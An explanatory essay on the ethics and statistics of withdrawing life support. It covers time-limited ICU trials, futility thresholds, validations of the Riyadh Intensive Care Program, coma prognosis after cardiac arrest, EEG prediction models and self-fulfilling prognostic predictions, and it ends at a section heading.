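Pain makes waiting more harmful. If three days of treatment have a burden of 3 instead of 1, waiting for even a perfect test scores 2 − 2.94, or −0.94, and immediate withdrawal is better. The two options are equal when the burden is about 2. In the Conroy case of 1985, as the US Supreme Court later described it, New Jersey's highest court allowed withdrawal without clear proof of the patient's wishes if there was some trustworthy evidence of them and the pain of continued life markedly outweighed its satisfactions.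 With no such evidence, it allowed withdrawal if the patient's suffering made treatment inhumane. Otherwise, it preferred to err on the side of preserving life.

Intensive care is burdensome even for patients without severe pain. In *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*, Rußwurm (2025) lists the loss of freedom, privacy, sleep and normal eating, and reports that about one patient in four develops delirium. Sedation can ease distress but can also hide the signs of waking that doctors hope to see.

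A patient may also survive with a disability that they would have refused to live with, an outcome the example leaves out. Suppose another 3% of patients would survive in a condition that they would value at −40, and the test cannot distinguish them from the 2% who would recover well. Waiting then scores 0.02 × 100 − 0.03 × 40 − 0.95 × 1, or −0.15, so withdrawing now is slightly better. Brennan's reply is strongest in this case, because a survivor who no longer needs life support has no treatment left to refuse.

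However, doctors seldom know what an unconscious patient would refuse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases, and a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences over time. A survivor who can communicate can correct a wrong guess about their wishes. For these reasons, Prince and colleagues would give some weight to a patient's future well-being as well as to predicted preferences, especially when the predicted preference is to limit life support.

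Waiting can also remove an option. Some patients with severe brain injuries need a ventilator only for the first days or weeks, and withdrawing it during that period leads to death. Later, a patient may breathe unaided but remain unconscious, leaving a family that waited for certainty with no ventilator to withdraw. Some legal systems still allow doctors to stop tube feeding, as happened in Cruzan's case, but death then takes longer and families may find the decision harder.

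Fear of missing this window leads people to decide early, when doctors know least. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy*, reports on 32,385 American patients who had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn after severe traumatic brain injury. The median time of withdrawal was 46.4 hours, although such patients can continue to recover for months or years. For strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, American guidelines advise waiting at least 48 hours before withdrawing treatment. A hospital that waits longer gets a more accurate prognosis but loses some chances to let the patient die quickly. Whether waiting is better depends on how the patient would have compared death with long-term unconsciousness.

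If another patient needs the bed, waiting may lead to that patient's death. Suppose this patient's survival is also worth 100. The gain of 1.02 from waiting disappears if keeping the first patient in the bed for three more days reduces the other patient's chance of survival by just over one percentage point. Either death would be irreversible, so irreversibility no longer favours either choice, and doctors have to compare how much each patient could gain from the bed.

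Prince and colleagues want to keep such rationing decisions separate from judgments that treatment cannot help. They cite research showing that doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping is its cost or the resources it uses. A family that knows the true reason can look for treatment at another hospital.

### Time-limited trials

A time-limited trial gives the benefit of waiting without a commitment to indefinite treatment. The doctors and the patient, or whoever speaks for the patient, agree to continue treatment for a set period and then decide again. They choose the signs of improvement in advance, such as coming off the ventilator, ending dialysis or waking adequately. Kruser, Ashana and colleagues, in *Defining the time-limited trial for patients with critical illness*, set out three options at the end: continue treatment aimed at recovery,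 change to care focused on comfort, or extend the trial.

The idea dates from 1983, when the federal commission that Brennan quoted argued that doctors can safely rule out a benefit only after trying the treatment. Rußwurm recommends such trials for patients with a very uncertain prognosis but sees no value in them for those whose outlook is already dismal. This agrees with the arithmetic, because waiting brings a burden and no benefit when nothing doctors could learn would change the decision.

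Some evidence suggests that a few days make a prognosis clearer. At the Saint-Louis hospital in Paris, doctors offered full intensive care for a limited period to cancer patients who might otherwise have been refused it. *Intensive care of the cancer patient* reports that none of the variables available at admission differed significantly between patients who survived intensive care and those who died. The patients who died had significantly more organ dysfunction only after the third day. A model restricted to the admission data would have had little information to distinguish the two groups.

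In evidence of this kind, some of the apparent gain in certainty may come from decisions to limit treatment. *Consensus statement for cancer patients requiring intensive care support* discusses a trial in which cancer patients whose organ failure had worsened after five days were at high risk of dying. Almost all the patients who died after that point had limits on their treatment, so nobody knows how they would have fared with full care.

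The right length for a trial varies with the illness. *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis* suggests one to four days for solid tumours with a poor prognosis, and up to 8 to 12 days for blood cancers or less severe acute illness. Rußwurm reports that among patients over 80, prognostic certainty increased until day seven and then levelled off, with around 30% of the uncertainty remaining. If the prognosis gets no clearer in the second week, another week of treatment adds burden but no option value, and the decision has to be made despite the remaining uncertainty.

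Only one prospective study has compared care before and after hospitals adopted time-limited trials. In *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021) trained intensive-care doctors at three public hospitals in California to use these trials by default. The study included 113 patients before the training and 96 after it, all with advanced illnesses and a doubtful chance of benefiting from intensive care.

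| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose families had a formal meeting with doctors | 60.2% | 95.8% |
| Observed meetings that identified signs of improvement to watch for | 20.9% | 88.1% |
| Patients on mechanical ventilation | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 8.7 days | 7.4 days |
| Deaths in hospital | 58.4% | 58.3% |

The stay became significantly shorter only among patients who died, from 10.1 days to 7.4. Rußwurm considers these results a sign that the trials can identify patients who will not benefit from further intensive care. The study was too small to establish that. With about 100 patients in each group, it could not exclude a rise or fall in mortality of 13 percentage points. It was also not randomised, and earlier family meetings may explain part of the change.

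The study by Chang and colleagues also did not test whether a time-limited trial would save patients who now die after an early withdrawal of treatment, a question that matters more for falsely pessimistic predictions. It excluded 45 patients who had moved to comfort care after the first discussions with doctors. The families of the remaining patients still wanted intensive treatment, so the study compared a time-limited trial with more open-ended care. In the invented example, that is the difference between 1.02 and −2.9.

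Other research leaves this question open. Kruser, Nadig and colleagues (2023), in *Time-limited trials for patients with critical illness*, reviewed 18 empirical studies and found that hospitals often carry out time-limited trials incompletely, partly because intensive-care staff rotate. If the doctor who agreed on the signs of improvement has left by the day of the decision, the new team may look for different signs. Hashimoto, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial*, describe a trial of this method in emergency departments. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the Californian study.

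A time-limited trial can harm patients too. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* discusses whether doctors should offer such a trial to people with a low chance of survival, and cites a study in which only 26% of intensive-care patients aged 80 or over had regained their previous level of function after a year. This objection is strongest when patients and families hear only about the chance of survival. To weigh the burden properly, they also need doctors to describe the days of treatment and the likely condition of survivors.

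More evidence may not bring agreement either. *Between doing everything or letting go* (Ten and Tsai, 2026) describes a composite case, drawn from several real ones, of a young man with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. After a week's trial, he had made no meaningful neurological recovery. His parents gradually accepted comfort care, but his wife asked how stopping could respect a man who had always talked about their future. The trial had settled the medical question, but the family still disagreed about what he would have wanted.

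### Can a number define futility?

Some doctors and ethicists would settle such disputes by calling treatment futile when its chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Prince and colleagues call thresholds such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% arbitrary, and add that a patient may reasonably want a treatment with a very low chance of success when the alternative is certain death. Under the threshold formula, each step down among these figures makes a wrongful withdrawal count about ten times as heavily.

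Surveys show no agreement on where to put the threshold. *Can physicians’ judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* reports the answers of 401 Japanese physicians and 1,136 laypeople. In that survey, 41.4% of the physicians and 33.5% of the laypeople named no threshold. The rest chose figures from 0% to 80% (physicians) and from 0% to 95% (laypeople). The median was 10% in both groups, but laypeople who named a threshold were more likely to choose zero, which means that no chance is too small to try (16.5%, compared with 7.2% of the physicians).

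The best argument for a common threshold is that clinicians' own thresholds vary so widely. *Healthcare professionals interpersonal variability and determinants of medical decision thresholds* asked staff at a French perinatal centre when they would consider it impossible to offer active treatment to an extremely premature baby. The median answer was a chance of survival without severe morbidity below 15%, but a quarter of the staff set the limit at 30% or higher, and answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A baby with a 20% chance could therefore receive treatment or not depending on who was on duty. With a published threshold, the same decision would apply to babies with the same chance, and parents would have something definite to challenge.

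Prince and colleagues distinguish the factual question of how likely a treatment is to succeed from the value judgment of what chance is too low. They argue that machine learning could improve the answer to the first question, which would give an institution's decisions a firmer basis if it had already agreed on a threshold. No model can determine what that threshold should be. Prince and colleagues would accept a black box if its greater accuracy outweighed the loss of transparency, provided that doctors or courts kept the final responsibility.

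One proposed minimum is that a model be at least as accurate as current human judgment, but that is a low bar for irreversible decisions. Rußwurm cites a study of critically ill patients with obstructive lung disease in which doctors estimated the chance of survival at 10%, while 40% survived. A model could improve greatly on that estimate and still be unfit to guide decisions to withdraw treatment.

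Institutions also differ in who may apply a threshold against a family's wishes. According to Prince and colleagues, Texas allows doctors to withdraw treatment they consider futile after consulting an ethics committee. Canada gives final authority to an independent board or the patient's substitute decision-maker. One proposal is to survey the public so that a hospital can tell whether a family's request falls within the range of views people reasonably hold. Such a survey could make it easier to publicly justify overruling a family, but the Japanese results suggest that the range would be very wide.

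Even a threshold that everyone accepted would not account for the value of waiting. Suppose two unconscious patients each have a 2% chance of recovery. One took an overdose of sedatives last night, and doctors will know much more once the drugs have left the body. The other has had the same test results for three weeks. If doctors considered treatment futile below a 5% chance of recovery, they would stop it for both patients, although only the first has much to gain from another three days.

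## How rare a false prediction of death must be, and how that can be shown

If wrongly withdrawing treatment is 99 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, doctors need to be 99% certain before they stop. They cannot get that certainty from a model's output alone. They also need a record of past predictions, which has to be long because the errors should be very rare. Doctors in Saudi Arabia began to build such a record in the 1980s.

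### The Riyadh Intensive Care Program

Most intensive-care scores estimate a probability of death from the patient's first day. The Riyadh program instead picked out individual patients who were going to die, using scores from every day of their stay. Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, describe the method. Staff calculated an APACHE II score each day, and the program increased it if organs were failing:

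organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + coefficient)

The coefficient came from the death rates of more than 5,500 earlier patients and generally rose with the number of failing organs and the days since they failed. It was 0.022 for one organ on the first day and 0.100 for three or more organs from the fifth day. An APACHE II score of 30 would therefore become 30.7 in the first case and 33 in the second. The program then applied fixed rules to the daily scores:

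| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 35 on the first day | Death predicted |
| Above 31 and up to 35 on the first day | Death predicted on the second day, unless the score has fallen by more than 2.5 |
| A later rise of more than 2.5 in one day, to above 27 | Death predicted |
| A slow rise that passes 35 | Death predicted |
| Anything else | No prediction |

Surgery or a serious complication of treatment can raise the score temporarily, so the program treated the day of such an event as a new first day.

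The doctors derived the program's rules from 100 patients and tested them on the next 210, of whom 72 died. The program predicted 37 of the deaths and did not predict death for any of the 138 survivors. A first-day APACHE II score above 35 would have identified only seven of the deaths. Nobody stopped treatment because of a prediction. Doctors used the program in only one decision, when it supported full treatment for a patient they had judged hopeless, and the patient survived.

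The cutoff of 35 was based on local experience. Among more than 600 patients in Riyadh, nobody with a first-day score above 35 had survived. In the data of William Knaus, who led the development of APACHE, 16% of such patients survived. Chang and colleagues suspected that other hospitals would need higher cutoffs and recommended at least a year of validation in each unit.

*Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) reports a later, larger test on 831 patients whose doctors did not know the predictions. The program predicted 109 of the 290 deaths (38%) and again made no false predictions. It made 40% of its predictions within 48 hours and 74% within a week.

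### What a record without errors proves

A model can have a real error rate and still make no errors in a test. Suppose it wrongly marks a fraction q of the patients who would survive. The chance that it marks none of n survivors is (1 − q)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

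q ≈ 3 / n

The 831 patients included 541 survivors, so by the "rule of three" the false positive rate could still have been as high as 3/541, or about 0.55%. There were 109 predictions of death, so by the same rule up to 3/109 of such predictions, or about 2.8%, could be wrong in the long run. A doctor deciding whether to stop treatment needs the second figure.

The choice of n can make a weak result look strong. In 1988 Chang and colleagues divided 3 by all 210 patients and reported a 1.4% long-term risk of false prediction. But 72 of those patients died, so a prediction of death could not have been false for them. Dividing by the 138 survivors gives a false positive rate of up to 2.2%. Dividing by the 37 predictions of death means that up to 8.1% of those predictions could be wrong.

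The larger test therefore guarantees only that about 97.2% of verdicts are correct. That is enough for someone who considers a wrongful withdrawal 30 times as bad as a wrongful continuation, but not for someone who considers it 99 times as bad. The next table shows how much evidence stricter standards require. The last column assumes that a model marks patients as often as the Riyadh program did in the larger test, about one in 7.6.

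| Share of wrong verdicts to rule out | Predictions of death needed, all correct | Intensive-care patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | about 460 |
| 1% | 300 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 23,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | about 229,000 |

Each false prediction raises the number of predictions needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two, so a model with one error would need about 470 predictions to rule out a 1% share of false predictions. A single hospital might not see enough patients in a century to meet the strictest standard in the table.

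The rule of three also accounts only for chance error in sampling. It assumes that future patients will resemble the test patients and receive similar care, and results from one hospital cannot establish that.

### Tests that found errors

In *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992) ran the program on data from 1,155 patients admitted to a teaching hospital's intensive care unit over 17 months. It had a specificity of 99.8% and a sensitivity of 14.8%, which means it correctly predicted about 31 of the 209 deaths.

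The number of false predictions of death is less clear. The paper's abstract mentions three in the latter part of the series, but three errors among 946 survivors would give a specificity of 99.7%, while two would give 99.8%. Given 31 correct predictions of death, two errors would make 6% of all such predictions wrong, and three would make 9%. With so few predictions, the long-run share that are wrong could be close to 20%.

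Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a change in the unit's antibiotic policy may have contributed to the errors. If so, better treatment saved patients who the old rules had predicted would die. The researchers were unwilling to recommend general use of such a program without a careful explanation of its meaning and dangers.

In the largest test, at Guy's Hospital in London, Atkinson and colleagues (1994) applied the program to 3,600 patients (*Identification of futility in intensive care*). It predicted that 137 would die, but six of them were still alive 90 days after leaving hospital, so 4.4% of the predictions of death were wrong. Two of the six died later, and the other four were alive with a good quality of life when the paper appeared. The specificity was again 99.8%.

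The program did much worse in Glasgow. Hope and Plenderleith (1995), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program mortality prediction algorithm*, found that it predicted death for 119 patients, 24 of whom recovered well enough to go home.

| Test | Patients | Predicted to die | Wrong | False positive rate | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, 1988 | 210 | 37 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Larger validation, reported in 1994 | 831 | 109 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
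| Jacobs and colleagues, 1992 | 1,155 | about 33 | 2 or 3 | 0.2–0.3% | 6–9% |
| Guy's Hospital, 1994 | 3,600 | 137 | 6 | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Glasgow, 1995 | 617 | 119 | 24 | 5.2% | 20.2% |

Chance cannot explain why there were false positives in Glasgow but none in the larger validation. If the true false positive rate had been 5.2% in the larger validation too, the probability of no errors among its 541 survivors would have been less than one in a trillion. The patients, their treatment or the way staff recorded the data must have differed.

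Most of the false predictions in Glasgow came from the rules about changes in the score. The same rules had made the program more sensitive in Riyadh, where they produced 27 of the 37 correct predictions in the 1988 test. Hope and Plenderleith concluded that too high a proportion of the program's predictions were wrong for it to be used in decisions about patients.

In August 1994 The Independent reported that David Bihari, a doctor at Guy's Hospital, had said on television that he would stop treatment for some patients on the program's prediction, even though it might be wrong in one case in 20. The hospital trust replied that it used the computer only to assess the unit's performance. A letter from Guy's in the same newspaper, *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, objected that doctors and families make these decisions and that the program was one of many sources of information.

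That defence is reasonable if the other information is independent of the prediction. A doctor who looks at the same failing organs and reaches the same conclusion is not much of a check. Chang and colleagues argued instead that doctors' own judgments also lead to withdrawal and might be less accurate. In a later comparison, 11% to 17% of doctors' and nurses' predictions of death were wrong, and none of the program's were. But the Glasgow result shows that a hospital cannot assume the program will keep that advantage with its own patients.

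### How specificity changes the cost of stopping

One argument for acting on the predictions was that it would save money. At Guy's, the marked patients accounted for 16.7% of all spending on intensive care. Chang and Bihari calculated that stopping treatment on the day of each prediction would have saved £745,213, assuming the patients died the next day. That was enough to treat 500 patients recovering from uncomplicated heart surgery.

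Their calculation covers 136 marked patients, six of whom survived. If the hospital had acted on the marks, it would have saved about £124,000 for each survivor who would have died as a result. Atkinson and colleagues give a similar figure, an effective intensive-care cost of £129,651 per survivor.

Small changes in specificity greatly change the trade-off between correct and false predictions of death. The series in Chang and Bihari had 3,498 admissions and 555 deaths, leaving 2,943 survivors. The table below keeps the number of correct predictions of death at 130 and changes only the false positive rate.

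| Specificity | False positive rate | Survivors marked as lost | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.96% | 0.04% | 1 | 1% |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 6 | 4% |
| 99% | 1% | 29 | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 147 | 53% |

At a specificity of 95%, which would be excellent for many medical tests, more than half of the predictions of death would be wrong. The original saving would then be about £5,000 for each patient who would have survived with treatment but died, plus whatever the hospital saved by not treating those patients.

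False predictions of death add up in intensive care because most patients there survive. The same false positive rate produces fewer errors where most patients have poor outcomes, as among people in a coma after cardiac arrest.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

When doctors restart a patient's heart, lack of oxygen may already have seriously damaged the brain. Many patients remain in a coma, and most deaths from this brain injury follow a decision to withdraw treatment. Doctors therefore need a way to tell who could still recover.

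Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after circulation returns. If the patient is still unconscious and doctors have ruled out sedation and other confounding causes, a poor outcome is likely when at least two of these signs are present:

| Sign | Time after circulation returns |
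|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 72 hours or later |
| No response in the sensory cortex on either side when staff stimulate a nerve in the arm | 24 hours or later |
| An electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) that is nearly flat, or alternates between flat stretches and bursts | After 24 hours |
| More than 60 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase, a protein from damaged nerve cells, in the blood | 48 hours, 72 hours or both |
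| Continuous, generalised muscle jerks for at least 30 minutes | Within 72 hours |
| Widespread brain injury on a CT or MRI scan | Depends on the scan |

Waiting matters because early signs can mislead. Many patients have a nearly flat EEG immediately after cardiac arrest, but in most of those who do well, continuous activity returns within 24 hours. Absent pupil reflexes predict outcome poorly in the first hours. After 96 hours, studies have found no false positives, although only 20–25% of the patients who do badly lack the reflexes at that point.

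One reason to require two signs is that both are less likely to be wrong than either alone. If each test wrongly marks 2% of the patients who would recover, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong for only 0.04% of those patients. But a sedative can suppress reflexes and flatten the EEG at the same time. If it causes all the errors, the combined rate stays at 2%. Doctors therefore have to exclude the effects of drugs before they count the signs.

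The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), its guideline on care after cardiac arrest, also recommends that doctors never rely on a single finding. It advises combining the results at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature has returned to normal and sedation has stopped. For patients who were cooled, that usually means at least five days after the arrest. The guideline allows doctors to consider a newer blood marker, neurofilament light chain, alongside other tests, but the guideline by Nolan and colleagues advises against using it because studies have not agreed on a cutoff that gives high specificity.

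Both guidelines treat a false prediction of a poor outcome as the worse error. The American Heart Association calls specificity the most important property of a test that predicts a poor outcome. The European guideline says that the false positive rate should ideally be zero but reports no consensus on how low it must be in practice. It cites a survey of 640 healthcare providers in which 51% put the acceptable rate of withdrawing treatment from patients who might otherwise recover at 0.1%.

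Nobody has shown that the method meets that standard. In two validation studies, the European rules produced no false positives, but the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were 1.2% and 3.4%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients who recovered well, with no false positives among them.

A larger analysis, *Prediction of good functional outcome decreases diagnostic uncertainty in unconscious survivors* (Lagebrant, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025), did find errors. It applied the 2021 version of the rules to 3,388 patients from four studies. The rules predicted a poor outcome for 874 patients, four of whom were living with moderate disability or better six months later. So 0.46% of these predictions were wrong, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.3%. The estimate meets a 99-to-1 standard, but the upper limit does not. In two of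 the four studies, doctors could withdraw treatment, which may have hidden further errors.

Three of the four errors arose because someone had misclassified an examination report. In the fourth case, the patient had a nearly flat EEG at 68 hours and no pupil or corneal reflexes on the fourth day. The reflexes had returned by 172 hours, when the doctors no longer suspected lingering sedation. The EEG and the reflexes were both abnormal probably because the same drugs had affected them. The doctors who assessed the patients during the trials had not classed any of the four as likely to do badly, so a careful bedside assessment could have caught these errors. But hospital staff misread reports too, and an estimate of the risk in practice should include such mistakes.

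The correct predictions behind the published specificity of 99.6% include 1,126 patients who recovered well but never entered the algorithm, because they responded to pain too well to qualify. Among the 436 patients who entered it and recovered well, the algorithm made four false predictions. That is a false positive rate of 0.9%, nine times the rate that most survey respondents chose.

These figures also depend on what counts as a poor outcome, which in most studies includes survival with severe disability as well as death. Lagebrant and colleagues identified five patients with two or more unfavourable signs who survived with moderately severe or severe disability. In their main analysis, they counted the predictions of a poor outcome for these patients as correct, though a patient who would have accepted such a life would consider them wrong.

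The rules keep their error rate low by leaving many cases undecided. Of the 2,079 patients who entered the algorithm, 1,205 (58%) received no clear prognosis, and 36% of those 1,205 recovered well. Requiring a prediction for every patient would have put these recoveries at risk.

Lagebrant and colleagues reduced the undecided share to 36% by including more patients and adding signs of a good outcome, such as a normal MRI scan, without any new false predictions of a poor outcome. Only 61% of the patients whom the new signs marked as likely to recover did so. That error rate would be unacceptable for predictions of death, but a patient wrongly predicted to recover stays on treatment, and doctors can reassess them.

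### EEG models and the 5% allowance

Reading an EEG takes expertise, and interpretations vary between readers. In a study of 845 patients, the patterns that the European guideline treats as strong evidence of a poor outcome had a specificity of only 93% when staff at each hospital read the recordings. An automated reading might be more consistent.

In 2023 the PhysioNet Challenge, an open competition, asked teams to predict recovery from coma after cardiac arrest. Krones, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deep Learning Approach to Predicting Neurological Recovery From Coma*, describe the task and their entry. The data came from 1,020 patients at seven hospitals, and teams could use 607 of them to train their models. The score was

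max TPR(θ), subject to FPR(θ) ≤ 0.05

Here θ is the threshold, TPR is the sensitivity for a poor outcome and FPR is the false positive rate. The organisers lowered the threshold as far as they could without predicting a poor outcome for more than 5% of the patients who recovered well, then measured what percentage of the patients with poor outcomes the model had found. A score of 0.53 means it found 53% of them.

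The Challenge score is a better measure than the AUC when false pessimism is the more serious error, because it ignores performance at thresholds that nobody should use. The two measures can rank models differently. In cross-validation by Krones and colleagues, one model had a higher AUC than another (0.836 against 0.818) but a lower Challenge score (0.447 against 0.537).

The score is unstable, however, because it depends on a few patients. The model that scored 0.447 reached 0.627 on the organisers' validation set and 0.53 on the final test set. If the 413 patients the organisers held back had outcomes in the same proportions as the training group, about 153 of them recovered well. The 5% allowance is then seven patients, so one or two unusual recordings can move the threshold.

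Other teams did better. *Predicting Coma Recovery after Cardiac Arrest with Residual Neural Networks* reports a score of 0.73 at 72 hours, which tied for first place in the unofficial phase. The same team scored only 0.19 at 12 hours, which is further evidence for waiting. Krones and colleagues also cite a 2021 model with a sensitivity of 66% at a specificity of 95%. These results are several years old, and newer models may well be better.

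A false positive rate of 5% is tolerable for comparing models in a competition but far too high for deciding whether to withdraw treatment. In a group of 1,000 patients with the same proportions of outcomes as the Challenge's training data, about 630 would do badly and 370 would recover well. A model with a score of 0.73 would correctly predict a bad outcome for 460 patients and wrongly predict one for about 18, so nearly 4% of those predictions would be wrong. At a score of 0.53, the share would be about 5%. If doctors stopped treatment for everyone predicted to do badly, about 18 people who could have recovered well would die, compared with fewer than one at the 0.1% rate that most survey respondents chose.

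The organisers could hardly have tested that stricter standard with their data. Even if a model made no false predictions for 153 patients who recovered well, its true false positive rate could still be 2%. The score also overstates how safely a hospital could use the model, because the organisers set the threshold after the outcomes were known. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance, and the false positive rate among its next patients may exceed 5%.

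More data would help, but there is still little of it. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* (Bonanno, Cardile and colleagues, 2025) found 21 eligible studies published between 2000 and 2024. Six of them covered a total of 2,731 patients in a coma. Even if all of these patients had recovered well, there would be too few to establish a false positive rate below 0.1%.

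An EEG model with a higher error rate could be useful if doctors treated its output as one sign among several. The local readings wrongly marked 7% of the patients who recovered well (a specificity of 93%), so a model that reliably kept to 5% would be an improvement. To show that it made the overall assessment safer, researchers would have to measure how often the model and another sign were wrong about the same patient. Nolan and colleagues call for prospective studies at several hospitals before doctors rely on automated readings.

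## Predictions that bring about the outcome they predict

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps cause the outcome it predicted. If doctors stop life support because a model or a set of tests predicted death, the patient dies whether the prediction was right or wrong. To measure how often such predictions are wrong, researchers have to find patients who recovered despite them. They can find such patients only where doctors continued treatment after the prediction.

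### How the mistake disappears

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctor and family agree to stop treatment, and he dies. The hospital's records contain a prediction of a poor outcome followed by a poor outcome. They would be the same even if Hans would have woken up a week later with continued treatment.

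The opposite mistake is visible, because if the tests wrongly suggest that Hans will recover, treatment continues and everyone sees that he does not wake. Mertens and colleagues worry that this one-sided feedback makes doctors more pessimistic over time. Doctors regularly see patients who survived with severe brain damage, but they never find out which of the patients who died could have recovered. An unexpected recovery makes doctors more cautious about stopping treatment, at least for a while, but it can happen only if someone continued treatment despite a poor prognosis.

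A hypothetical example shows how this affects a model's error rates. Suppose a model flags 100 comatose patients as having no chance of recovery, but 10 of them would recover with full treatment. It does not flag another 300 patients, who recover well. Doctors stop treatment for 90 of the flagged patients, including 9 of the 10 who could have recovered.

| | If all 100 received full treatment | After doctors stop treatment for 90 |
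|---|---|---|
| Marked patients with a poor outcome | 90 | 99 |
| Marked patients who recover | 10 | 1 |
| Share of wrong verdicts | 10% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The model looks ten times as reliable as it is. Its prediction was correct for 81 of the 90 patients, who would have had a poor outcome anyway. Mertens and colleagues call such predictions "operative", because they changed how the patient died but not whether the outcome was poor. They call the other nine, which were wrong, "transformative". The 81 correct predictions are no use as evidence, because nobody can tell them apart from the nine mistakes.

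### How the mistake reaches the next model

Suppose developers train a second model on these records. Of the 100 marked patients, 99 had a poor outcome, so the new model gives similar patients a 99% risk when the real figure is 90%. A doctor who stops treatment when the risk is above 95% would continue at 90% but stop at 99%. If doctors stop treatment for all of the next 100 such patients, all 100 die, and the data for a third model contain no recoveries.

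Hidden mistakes can also distort the evaluation of a new test before any hospital adopts it, because researchers usually evaluate the test on patients whose doctors rely on older ones. If an older test wrongly predicts that a patient won't recover, and the patient dies after doctors stop treatment, a new test that made the same mistake appears to be right, while a better test that correctly predicted recovery appears to be wrong.

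Such mistakes do happen with older tests. Mertens and colleagues cite a study of the nerve-stimulation test used after cardiac arrest, in which the false positive rate was 7.7% after adjusting for withdrawal of treatment. Most studies report much lower rates.

Doctors may also learn the new test's results during the study and act on them. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the results, but only nine of 73 studies in one review reported doing so. Hiding them would sometimes harm the patient. For example, an EEG being tested as a predictor may also reveal seizures that need treatment.

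When models are repeatedly retrained on the results of earlier deployed models, they tend to rely more and more on the majority population, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict. Mistakes about a minority group could then last longer.

### More deaths and a higher AUC

After a hospital starts using a model, it may check whether the model still ranks patients well. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can pass this check while harming patients.

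Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those likely to survive for six months. It builds a model from the records of past patients, all of whom received radiotherapy. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now refuses radiotherapy to the patients it would help most.

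The following numbers are invented. The hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the fast-growing group and 60% of the slow-growing group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the fast-growing group survive that long.

| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing: survived / died | 40 / 60 | 20 / 80 |
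| Slow-growing: survived / died | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy. Under the old policy there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived. In 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, the patient who died had a fast-growing tumour and the survivor a slow-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,800 pairs both patients had the same kind of tumour, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000, or 0.60.

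Under the new policy there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs, of which 4,800 are correct and 4,000 are ties. The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. The same model now ranks patients better because the group with the worse prognosis has even worse outcomes than before.

The proof covers a deliberately simple case:

- Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth.
- There is one treatment, which a patient either receives or does not, and one yes-or-no outcome.
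- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only one of the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Suppose doctors then treat only the group with the better prognosis, and the treatment harms neither group. The AUC cannot fall, however well the model ranked patients at the start, because the gap in outcomes between the groups widens or stays the same. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the worse prognosis loses a treatment that may have helped. If they used to treat no one, the group with the better prognosis gains a treatment that may help.

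Either a higher or a lower AUC can accompany harm or benefit. Suppose a hospital has never used radiotherapy, and patients with slow-growing tumours do equally well without it. The hospital starts to treat patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival rises from 20% to 40%, which saves 20 lives per 100 patients, but the model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. If the hospital judged the model by its AUC, it might withdraw a policy that was working.

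Real patients differ in many ways, and doctors have seldom treated them all alike, so a hospital usually cannot tell from a change in AUC whether a model did harm. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful cases occurred even with moderate treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors also use predictions this way in practice. For example, prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

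### What calibration can reveal

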